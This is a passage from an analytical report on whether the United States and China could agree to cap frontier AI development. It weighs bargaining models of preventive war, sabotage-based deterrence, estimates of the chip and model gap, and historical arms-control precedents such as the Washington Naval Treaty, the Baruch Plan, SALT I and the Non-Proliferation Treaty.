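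Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that deterrence can work without perfect information, because AI companies are hard to protect from spies and a large project leaves many traces. States have also lived with vague red lines in other disputes. They suggest treating the full automation of AI research as the point at which rivals would intervene.

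These replies are stronger on detection than on recovery. If the leader could rebuild within three periods, sabotage at a 50 percent chance of dominance would be worth only about 0.04 to the riser, rather than 0.135. The riser, like a leader that relies on sabotage, might have to repeat the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that a leader which expects repeated sabotage has little reason to begin, but that holds only if the leader believes its rival would keep taking the same risk.

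Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with denial. A United States that is 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to attack. If Washington protects its data centres and keeps Chinese spies out to preserve its lead, it weakens the deterrent and gives China a reason to act before the protection is complete. If it leaves them exposed, China can use sabotage to block the American lead. Even this substitute for an agreement requires some negotiation, because each government has to tell the other which projects it would attack, and a shared understanding of what neither may build is already part of a cap.

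## Whether rising powers have accepted limits that kept them behind

Rising powers have sometimes accepted limits that kept them behind, but rarely when they expected to catch up soon. Japan agreed in 1922 to a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States. The Soviet Union rejected American plans to limit nuclear weapons in 1946 and 1964, then signed an agreement in 1972, when it had nearly caught up. In 1963 China refused to join a ban on nuclear tests, and more recently it refused to join the limits on American and Russian arsenals. Yet most countries have promised, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to build nuclear weapons.

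### Japan and the naval ratio

In late 1921 the United States invited the other naval powers to Washington and proposed that they all stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. The American, British and Japanese fleets would stay at a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty they signed the following February limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each and Japan to 315,000.

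The Japanese navy wanted a fleet 70 percent the size of the American one, rather than 60 percent. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 percent, the American fleet would be only 43 percent larger. If Japan had 60 percent, the American fleet would be 67 percent larger, and by the planners' own reckoning Japan might lose. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the American navy had reached much the same assessment, and the American delegation held out for 60 percent for that reason.

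At the Washington Conference, Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted a limit that kept Japan's navy smaller than America's. Kato, an admiral and the serving navy minister, overrode his own officers' protests by arguing that Japan needed good relations with Washington and healthy finances. In return, Japan got Article XIX of the treaty, which banned new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, agreed to the ban because he thought Congress would never pay for major bases there in peacetime. Without those bases, the American fleet would struggle to reach Japan early in a war, so Japan became the strongest power in its own region despite its smaller navy.

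Japan also had little to gain from an unrestricted race. The United States had begun a huge building programme in 1916 and had a far larger economy, so without a treaty Japan would probably have ended up with less than 60 percent of American battleship tonnage. Although Japan was a rising power in East Asia, it was not likely to gain on the United States in battleships. American codebreakers were also reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent if pressed.

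The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and any party could then leave if it had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, three years after it occupied Manchuria. EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* attributes Japan's dissatisfaction largely to the question of parity. In January 1936, Japanese delegates walked out of the talks on a successor treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were sure they would win any naval race that followed.

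The ratio had not worsened for Japan in the meantime. The United States had spent years building less than the treaty allowed, and a second treaty in 1930 had given Japan about 70 percent in some smaller classes of ship and equality in submarines. But the admirals who had resented the ratio in 1922 now had much more influence, and no one had Kato's authority to overrule them. Whether a rising state accepts a limit can depend on who governs it, which is hard to predict 15 years ahead.

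In Article XIX of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines. This worked well as compensation for Japan because the United States could not easily take it back. New bases would take years to build, whereas a later government might stop promised payments. The concession made the American commitment more credible, but it left the United States exposed if Japan left the treaty. Guam and the Philippines fell within months when war came in 1941.

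### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

When the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The plan would eventually have left no country with bombs, so the Soviet Union would not have had to stay behind permanently. The dispute was mainly about what would happen before then.

Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with supplies of uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a control system was working and the penalties for violations were in place. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan also required an early survey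 of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up very little, and the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost almost nothing, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the steps. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb.

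The Baruch Plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's proposal would have removed the American advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building bombs of their own. Even after full disarmament, American scientists would have known how to make a bomb, so the United States would have started ahead if the agreement collapsed. A ban on frontier AI would also leave the leading state with a head start if it collapsed, because researchers who had trained the most advanced models would remember how.

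The State Department report on which Baruch based his plan partly addressed this problem by proposing to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that a collapse would leave no state with all of them. Baruch kept the dispersal but warned of its risk. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb, but one that seized a plant on its territory might do it in 12 months.

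A better sequence of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, discusses Soviet cables which show that Moscow shifted somewhat on inspection. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. But Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his.

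The Americans had lost interest too. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda, and they consider the failure overdetermined. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech.

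### From a missile freeze to SALT

By 1964 the United States had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. That January, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of both countries' strategic missiles, bombers and defences. According to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), begun in 1968 and now declassified, Soviet diplomats complained that the freeze left out shorter-range missiles and would permit a planned NATO nuclear force. In August, after the Americans explained how they would verify the freeze, the Soviets objected that the plan involved too much inspection. The agency concluded that the Soviet Union "was not willing to accept measures which preserved U.S. nuclear superiority".

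That is an American judgment of Soviet motives, and a Soviet negotiator hinted in private that something might be possible without the inspections. But inspection was probably not the only obstacle. In late July, before the Americans presented their full position on verification, a British minister told Parliament that the Russians "still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard 1964).

Gromyko, by then foreign minister, proposed that both countries keep a small "nuclear umbrella", perhaps fewer than 100 missiles each, until disarmament was complete. This would have brought the two sides close to equality early on, and the United States refused partly because it would have ended American superiority. The Soviet Union, the rising power, also rejected the American offer of a freeze.

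American officials also considered timing. The United States was proposing at the same time that both countries stop producing nuclear material for weapons. Soviet stocks were much smaller, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might one day no longer favour the United States. In 1965 they opposed a ban on large underground tests because the Soviets led in large weapons and could use the small tests that remained legal to catch up elsewhere. Bargaining theory predicts that a leader will make such calculations, and the Chiefs made them about particular weapons as well as overall power.

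Over the next eight years the Soviet Union built missiles much faster than the United States. Moscow agreed in the summer of 1968 to discuss limits, and *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (Downs, 1968) linked the decision to the Soviet Union's new strength. The two countries signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972, one of which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. The Soviet Union could also have more launchers on submarines, up to 950 against 710 for the United States.

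The United States, the former leader, accepted a lower limit on launchers than the Soviets. It gave up little by doing so, since it was not planning to build more launchers in those five years. The agreement also did not limit bombers or missiles that carried several warheads, and the United States was ahead in both. The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted both countries to two small missile defence sites each, which spared the Soviets an expensive race against American technology.

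The launcher freeze expired in 1977, though both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement. Their destructive power had grown under the freeze because both added warheads to the missiles they were allowed. As the Soviets added theirs, American officials began to worry that a first strike could destroy American missile silos. A cap on training compute that did not limit algorithms could fail in a similar way. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date and lasted 30 years, until the United States, by then far stronger than Russia, withdrew in 2002.

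### China's refusals

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and could go on testing underground. China was about a year from its first test, which it planned to hold above ground. Beijing refused to sign, calling the treaty "a big fraud" and saying its purpose was to protect the monopoly of the three powers that had drafted it. France, an American ally with a young nuclear programme, also refused, so hostility to the American-led order can't fully explain the refusals.

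The United States considered using force to stop China's nuclear programme. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson use declassified records to show that Kennedy had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about action against the programme in July 1963, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964, Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. A State Department study had found that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify attacking. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. A leading state's threat can make a rising state accept a limit only if the coming shift in power is worth fighting over, and in 1964 American officials thought it wasn't.

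China became more willing to limit testing once it had less need to test. It announced in 1986 that it would hold no more tests in the atmosphere, and in September 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, two months after its last one. China had by then carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. The ban therefore preserved a large American lead in experience, but China already had weapons that worked. (Neither country has ratified the treaty.)

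China has repeatedly refused to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal. New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2020 the first Trump administration insisted that China join any successor treaty. China then had perhaps 300 warheads, and its senior arms control official, Fu Cong, replied that Beijing would be happy to take part if the United States came down to China's level. In 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

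New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Trump had not accepted Vladimir Putin's offer to observe its limits for another year, and called instead for a new and better treaty, which his administration wanted China to join. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that China's forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and that China would not join disarmament negotiations at that stage.

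By then China had about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A freeze would have held China to roughly a sixth of the American stockpile. An equal ceiling at New START's level would have let it more than double its arsenal, so Beijing would have lost little by accepting one, apart from the secrecy it would lose to inspections. But an equal ceiling is much less attractive to Washington than a freeze, because it would allow China parity.

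### The treaty most states accepted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the best evidence that states will accept lasting inferiority. It recognises only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, and it requires every other member to give up nuclear weapons. Its first term was 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. About 190 states now belong.

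Some of the states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states could have built a bomb. In 1965 the State Department named five "key potential nuclear nations": India, Israel, Sweden, Japan and West Germany. Japan and West Germany, which had two of the fastest-growing economies in the world, eventually joined the treaty, as did Sweden. India and Israel never have. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Israel has a nuclear arsenal that it does not acknowledge.

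Protection accounts for much of this difference. West Germany and Japan were under the American nuclear umbrella, and could have lost it by building their own weapons. India had no such ally and had fought a war with China in 1962. Shortly before the Chinese test in 1964, an American committee recommended privately assuring India of support against a Chinese attack. After the test, India's prime minister publicly raised the question of guarantees. President Johnson promised that states without nuclear weapons could count on American support against nuclear blackmail, but this was much weaker than an alliance. A formal guarantee wasn't always necessary, since Sweden was neutral and still chose not to build nuclear weapons.

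Members also got help with civilian nuclear power, a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. They can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. The leading states also gave something up. For years Moscow would not accept a treaty that allowed the NATO nuclear force, fearing the force would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the superpowers settled that dispute between 1964 and 1966, clearing the way for the treaty.

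The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker evidence that China would accept a permanent American lead in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but neither had to stay behind the other. China stayed out until 1992, then joined as one of the five recognized nuclear powers because it had tested a weapon before the treaty's cut-off date. No great power that was developing a bomb and had no ally to protect it has joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state.

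A closer parallel in AI would be an agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep the most dangerous models from third countries. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, proposes something like this for models that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. That may be easier to negotiate than a cap on each other's AI, but it would not settle which of the two could develop AI further.

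### What separates acceptance from refusal

| Proposed limit | Weaker side's prospects without it | What the weaker side was offered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan would probably fall further behind | A ban on new bases near Japan | Accepted, then left after 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A Soviet bomb within a few years | American disarmament at a later stage | Refused |
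| Test ban, 1963 | A Chinese bomb within about a year | Little of value to China | Refused |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Rapid Soviet growth | An end to American growth as well | Refused |
| SALT I, 1972 | The two sides roughly level | More launchers, and limits on American defences | Accepted |
| Limits on China's arsenal, since 2020 | Rapid Chinese growth | No definite ratio | Refused |

The weaker side's prospects in an arms race explain these decisions better than the size of the gap does. Japan signed when it expected to lose an unrestricted race, while the Soviet Union and China refused when they expected to gain from one. This gives some support to those who would deny China chips first and negotiate later, since the American building programme probably helped persuade Japan to sign. But Stalin refused limits even though the American monopoly of 1945 was a far greater advantage than any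 lead in battleships. Japan, the poorer country, would have had to spend more every year to compete in battleships, whereas the Soviet Union needed one great effort to build a bomb that would make it much safer.

Economic strain makes a rising state more likely to accept limits mainly when the race requires sustained spending. The Soviet Union in 1946 was poor and had just lost more than 20 million people, yet it paid for the bomb. Fear of a worse race also helps, but only if the weaker state expects to be the one that suffers. Soviet leaders had reason to expect this from a race in missile defences in 1972, but not from a race in missiles in 1964.

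SALT I is poor evidence for a freeze because the Soviets accepted the limit after they had caught up. It mostly supports setting a cap later, closer to parity. The agreement was also less risky to sign because it lasted only five years, but a leader gains less from a limit that expires so soon. A possible compromise, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is for states to accept a limit for a fixed term and then decide whether to make it permanent.

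Differences in inspection make all these comparisons less certain. The Washington treaty had no inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union monitored SALT I with satellites. The Baruch Plan and the missile freeze would have sent foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, which a secretive government might have refused even on equal terms. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that inspection can fail because it exposes too much. In 1963 the two countries failed to agree to ban all nuclear tests, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. China's refusal of the narrower ban is clearer evidence, since that treaty required no inspections.

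Ferguson draws a more hopeful lesson for AI. He accepts that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. This may be good advice to Beijing, but the precedents give little reason to expect China to follow it. Stalin in 1946 and Mao in 1963 were in a similar position, and both decided to build nuclear weapons. Ferguson also thinks that a frightened China might instead try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories.

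The evidence is also thin in other ways. Six proposals are even fewer than the ten overtakings behind Organski and Kugler's statistics. They are also not independent, since the United States was a leader in all six and the Soviet Union was the weaker side in three. Historians know most about offers that governments made in public. The table omits any case in which a leader never proposed a limit because it expected a refusal, or a rising power quietly agreed to hold back.

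AI would also be harder to limit than the weapons in these cases. Negotiators could count battleships and missile silos, and a ratio of 5:3 had an obvious meaning. Nobody has a comparable unit for AI capability, and a ratio of chips would barely reflect differences in algorithms. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are much less valuable once a state can survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. That levelling-off made it easier for the superpowers to accept rough parity in 1972, and for China to stop testing in 1996. Without it, a state that is behind in AI has more reason to keep developing it, provided it expects to narrow the gap.

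## How large the shift in power would be, and which way it would run

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to shift power between nuclear-armed states far enough to justify preventive attacks or an intensive arms race. More AI may always be useful, but he thinks there is a limit to what any amount of it could achieve against a country with nuclear weapons. His own model of preventive war nonetheless underlies much of the case that no cap would bind.

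Fearon's argument starts from how nuclear weapons changed war. Before 1945, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population, so its safety depended on the size of its forces and of the economy that paid for them. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without winning a battle. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it, and the United States has not been able to coerce it into giving up its weapons. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. Explosive economic growth from AI would therefore not let one nuclear power conquer another, however much it changed their national products, which Organski and Kugler used to measure power.

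A state could escape this situation only with a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could use decoys to make the task harder. Hacking might disable a rival's command systems for a time, but governments can isolate those systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

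A perfect missile shield looks even less likely. Missiles can change course at random, and a state that feared a shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory or hide them on the seabed. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which sets out arguments on both sides, lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as one reason to doubt that superintelligence would give a state a decisive strategic advantage.

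Fearon allows some exceptions. An AI that could control people's minds would defeat all these precautions, though he considers that fanciful. More plausibly, the first state to use AI well in battle might seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. This is a large exception, since Taiwan is one of the most likely causes of a war between China and the United States. On the whole, though, Fearon expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

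### A smaller shift and a costlier attack

If Fearon is right, two terms in his model change. In the running example, the riser's share of power goes from 0.3 to 0.6, and the leader attacks if war would cost it less than 0.24, even if the riser concedes as much as it can. If nuclear weapons keep most of the growth in AI from becoming bargaining power and the riser reaches only 0.4, that threshold falls to 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.06. If the riser reached no more than about 0.33, the leader would have no reason to attack, however low the cost, because one period of concessions could make up for its whole decline.

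Nuclear weapons also make an attack riskier. Suppose the only downside of attacking is a chance of escalation to a nuclear war that leaves the leader with nothing. The leader would accept a chance of up to 34 percent to stop the shift to 0.6, but no more than about 9 percent to stop the shift to 0.4.

A smaller shift also makes a freeze easier to agree on. The rising state would accept one without compensation if it put the risk of a shared catastrophe above about 23 percent, rather than 47 percent. But the leader would also gain less from locking in its position, so safety would become either side's main reason to want a cap. Fearon sees more need for cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks Washington and Beijing could share an interest in preventing this, though he expects limits to be hard to enforce because the same research has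 enormous civilian benefits.

His argument is strongest for invasion and threats to a country's vital interests. In his 1995 model, however, a declining state fears a worse peace, which can mean losing influence over trade, technology or allies without losing territory. Nuclear weapons do little to protect against such losses. The United States would be very unlikely to risk a nuclear war to prevent them, but it might consider covert sabotage, which nuclear threats do less to deter.

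### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, governments may not agree with him. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it arrives or what it does. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

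Even a small chance of a decisive strategic advantage can undo much of the reassurance that Fearon offers. Suppose the leader expects the smaller shift, to 0.4, but sees a 20 percent chance that the riser will gain total dominance instead. The leader's threshold for attacking then rises from 0.06 to about 0.17.

Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to oversell AI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has limited influence over beliefs about that potential, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors. In September 2026, Trump did the opposite of what Mueller recommends when he said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

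But a state with a motive to attack will do so only if deterrence fails. Mueller points out that hostility between states is common but war is rare, and that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks. He worries more about limited attacks that look low-risk or easy to deny. He also says China may not want to stop American progress. It might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, attacking American AI companies would destroy the work China hoped to exploit, so spying on them would make more sense.

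*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for how a preventive war might start and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. This judgement rests on political analysis, and the summary gives no figure for it. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four variables (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*): the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well different forms of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The risk of preventive attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

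Three of these variables have counterparts in the bargaining model. The model fixes the remaining one by assuming that a stronger riser will demand everything its power allows. If the leader thinks there is only an even chance of such demands, and otherwise expects today's division to continue, its threshold in the original example falls from 0.24 to 0.105. Better political relations can therefore reduce the danger without any change in the balance of power.

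Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is probably because a state that already has AGI could use it to attack more easily and effectively, while a state trying to stop its rival has to act on a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet. A state with a monopoly would be ahead but expect to decline, like the dominant states in Copeland's theory. A cap set below the level at which a monopoly could arise would keep either country from facing the temptation to fight to preserve one.

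### Whether China is catching up

The usual story of a rising China and a declining United States holds only if the gap between them closes. In 2026, the evidence on whether it was closing changed every few months. In April, Kyle Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

The gap seemed to shrink quickly over the summer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described as practically matching Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. By October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of only about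 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

The comparison looked quite different by late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index that combines many tests, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, but American companies had also released better models.

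Percentage gaps like these depend heavily on which tests are included. If both countries' models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the gap on that test is small even if the models differ widely in other ways. A lag in months is easier to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. Tom's Hardware says the lag could reach nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. Reuters reported that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

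DeepSeek startled American investors in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones. If China is still about six months behind almost two years later, it has kept pace without catching up, and neither country is clearly declining, at least in frontier models. But a constant lag in months doesn't guarantee a constant gap in power. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a six-month lag will amount to twice as much progress.

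### Chips and automated research

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary more than estimates of the lag. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the American share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Parrack's 2026 figure was about nine to one, and 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly sixteen to one. The estimates may differ because the advantage has grown since 2024 or because they count smuggled and rented chips differently. All three put the United States ahead, and planned spending also suggests an American lead. As of April, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest $53 billion over three years.

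America's total computing power overstates the advantage of any one American developer, because many companies share it. The AI Futures Project expected that China could put 10 percent of the world's computing power into a single national project, while the largest American project would have 15 to 20 percent. By concentrating its chips, China could therefore reduce a fivefold disadvantage to twofold or less.

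China is also making more of its own chips. Kyle Chan testified that Chinese products made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. Chinese manufacturers hoped to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. Individual Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's, and China cannot buy the machines that make the best chips. AI Futures Project thinks China could produce significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American controls stay weak, or in the late 2030s if Washington enforces them strictly.

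Timing therefore affects which country is rising. If AI begins to transform its own development in 2027 or 2028, the United States will have far more chips to exploit the change. If this happens in the 2030s, AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position. American policy can also affect which country is rising. The group expects the American lead to fall almost to zero by 2030 under loose controls, and to remain strong to 2035 and beyond under strict ones.

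Automated research could widen the gap because AI systems would do work that now requires scarce human talent, and the country with more chips could run more of them. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplies the research workforce a thousandfold and every added researcher is as good as the best human. Progress in that case is only 25 times faster, because researchers still need chips to test their ideas. By this estimate, China's larger supply of engineers would make little difference.

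At 25 times the normal speed, a country that started six months early would make over 12 years of ordinary progress before its rival began. The 25-fold figure comes from a model of near-superintelligent AI, not from measurements of what AI contributes to research today. The calculation also leaves out theft and imitation, which could give the follower some of the leader's progress. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, but his statement does not establish that the acceleration is anywhere near this large, or that it is widening the American lead.

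### Models are only part of power

A better model makes a country more powerful only once companies, factories and armed forces use it. RAND (2026) describes competition in AI as five related races, including those to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt it throughout the economy. A country can lead in one race and trail in another.

According to Kyle Chan, Chinese policymakers care more about adopting AI than about AGI. They want AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, and they think China's factories give it an advantage in robotics. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match China's scale of production.

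Chinese models have also spread abroad because they are cheap and most are free to download. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching mainly to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. But their spread doesn't necessarily make China more powerful. An American company that runs a Chinese model on American computers becomes more productive, and China may earn little from it. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

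Military adoption may depend even less on having the best model. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He suspects that AI's most important military effect will be to make the defence industry more efficient, which depends largely on how well a country governs itself. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. Slower adoption makes a sudden shift in power less likely and gives a country with weaker models more time to catch up by using them well.

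In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns against treating every Chinese strength as evidence that China is winning. She argues that American officials and commentators often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, or one successful company for a whole industry. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody gave her a clear answer.

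### Who would want a cap early

Which country has reason to hurry depends on which way power would shift. In the running example, China now has 0.3 of the power and the United States 0.7. For this example, the table below shows the risk of a shared catastrophe above which each country would prefer a permanent freeze at today's shares to an uncapped race.

| China's share without a cap | Declining state | United States prefers a freeze | China prefers a freeze |
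|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 0.6 | United States | Even with no risk | Above 47% |
| Rises to 0.4 | United States | Even with no risk | Above 23% |
| Stays at 0.3 | Neither | At any risk | At any risk |
| Falls to 0.1 | China | Above 20% | Even with no risk |

If China's share is going to fall, the usual roles reverse, so China should seek a freeze as soon as possible and the United States has reason to delay. China's position would resemble that of Japan in 1921, which accepted a smaller fleet because it expected to do worse in an unrestricted race. China would also be the state with a motive for preventive war. Even if the United States conceded everything in the first period, China would do better to attack if the cost of war was below 0.11.

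American chip controls may therefore make China more willing to sign a cap and the United States less interested in one. They could also increase the danger of an attack before a cap is agreed. China's nuclear arsenal reduces this danger if it convinces Beijing that falling behind in AI would not leave China at Washington's mercy.

A freeze is easiest when the gap is steady, because neither country would give up expected gains. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.56 to the United States and 0.24 to China, less than the 0.7 and 0.3 they would keep under a freeze. China's lag has been stable at about six months, which is closer to this case than headlines about China closing the gap suggest. The fit is imperfect, since China may be gaining in other ways.

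Suppose the American lead in models is growing while China gains just as much from adoption, so the balance would stay the same without a cap. A cap on training alone would stop the American gains but not the Chinese ones. If China's share then rose to 0.5, the cap would be worth 0.52 to the United States, less than the 0.56 it expects from racing. Washington would refuse, although it would have accepted a cap that kept the balance steady. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues has this weakness because it does not cap the use of existing models.

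### When the two governments disagree

Each government acts on its own forecast, and the two may conflict. Suppose the United States expects China's share to fall to 0.1 and so values an uncapped future without catastrophe at 0.88, while China expects its own share to rise to 0.6 and values that future at 0.57. These values add up to 1.45, but there is only 1 to divide, so no cap can satisfy both governments unless they put the risk of catastrophe above about 31 percent.

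A deal is much easier if each side fears that it is declining. The United States then expects 0.43 and China 0.12, so both would gladly accept a freeze at today's shares, even with no shared risk. But the same fears give both governments a motive to attack. Pessimism on both sides could therefore lead quickly to either an agreement or a war, depending on whether the governments are already talking when it sets in.

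Better information about the gap would help if both governments were overconfident, since at least one would have to lower its expectations, but it could end a deal if both were fearful. If an independent assessment showed that the American lead was growing, Washington would lose much of its interest in a freeze. Both sides also have reasons to mislead. China can ask for more compensation if it seems to be catching up, but appearing to catch up also invites tighter American controls.

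American anxiety about China has not produced much demand for a joint freeze. Qian argues that it instead makes a larger lead a condition for slowing down. Fear of being overtaken is a sensible reason not to slow down alone, since the rival could keep going and gain ground, but it is a poor reason to reject a freeze that binds both countries. A declining state should want such a freeze, provided it can trust the other side to comply.

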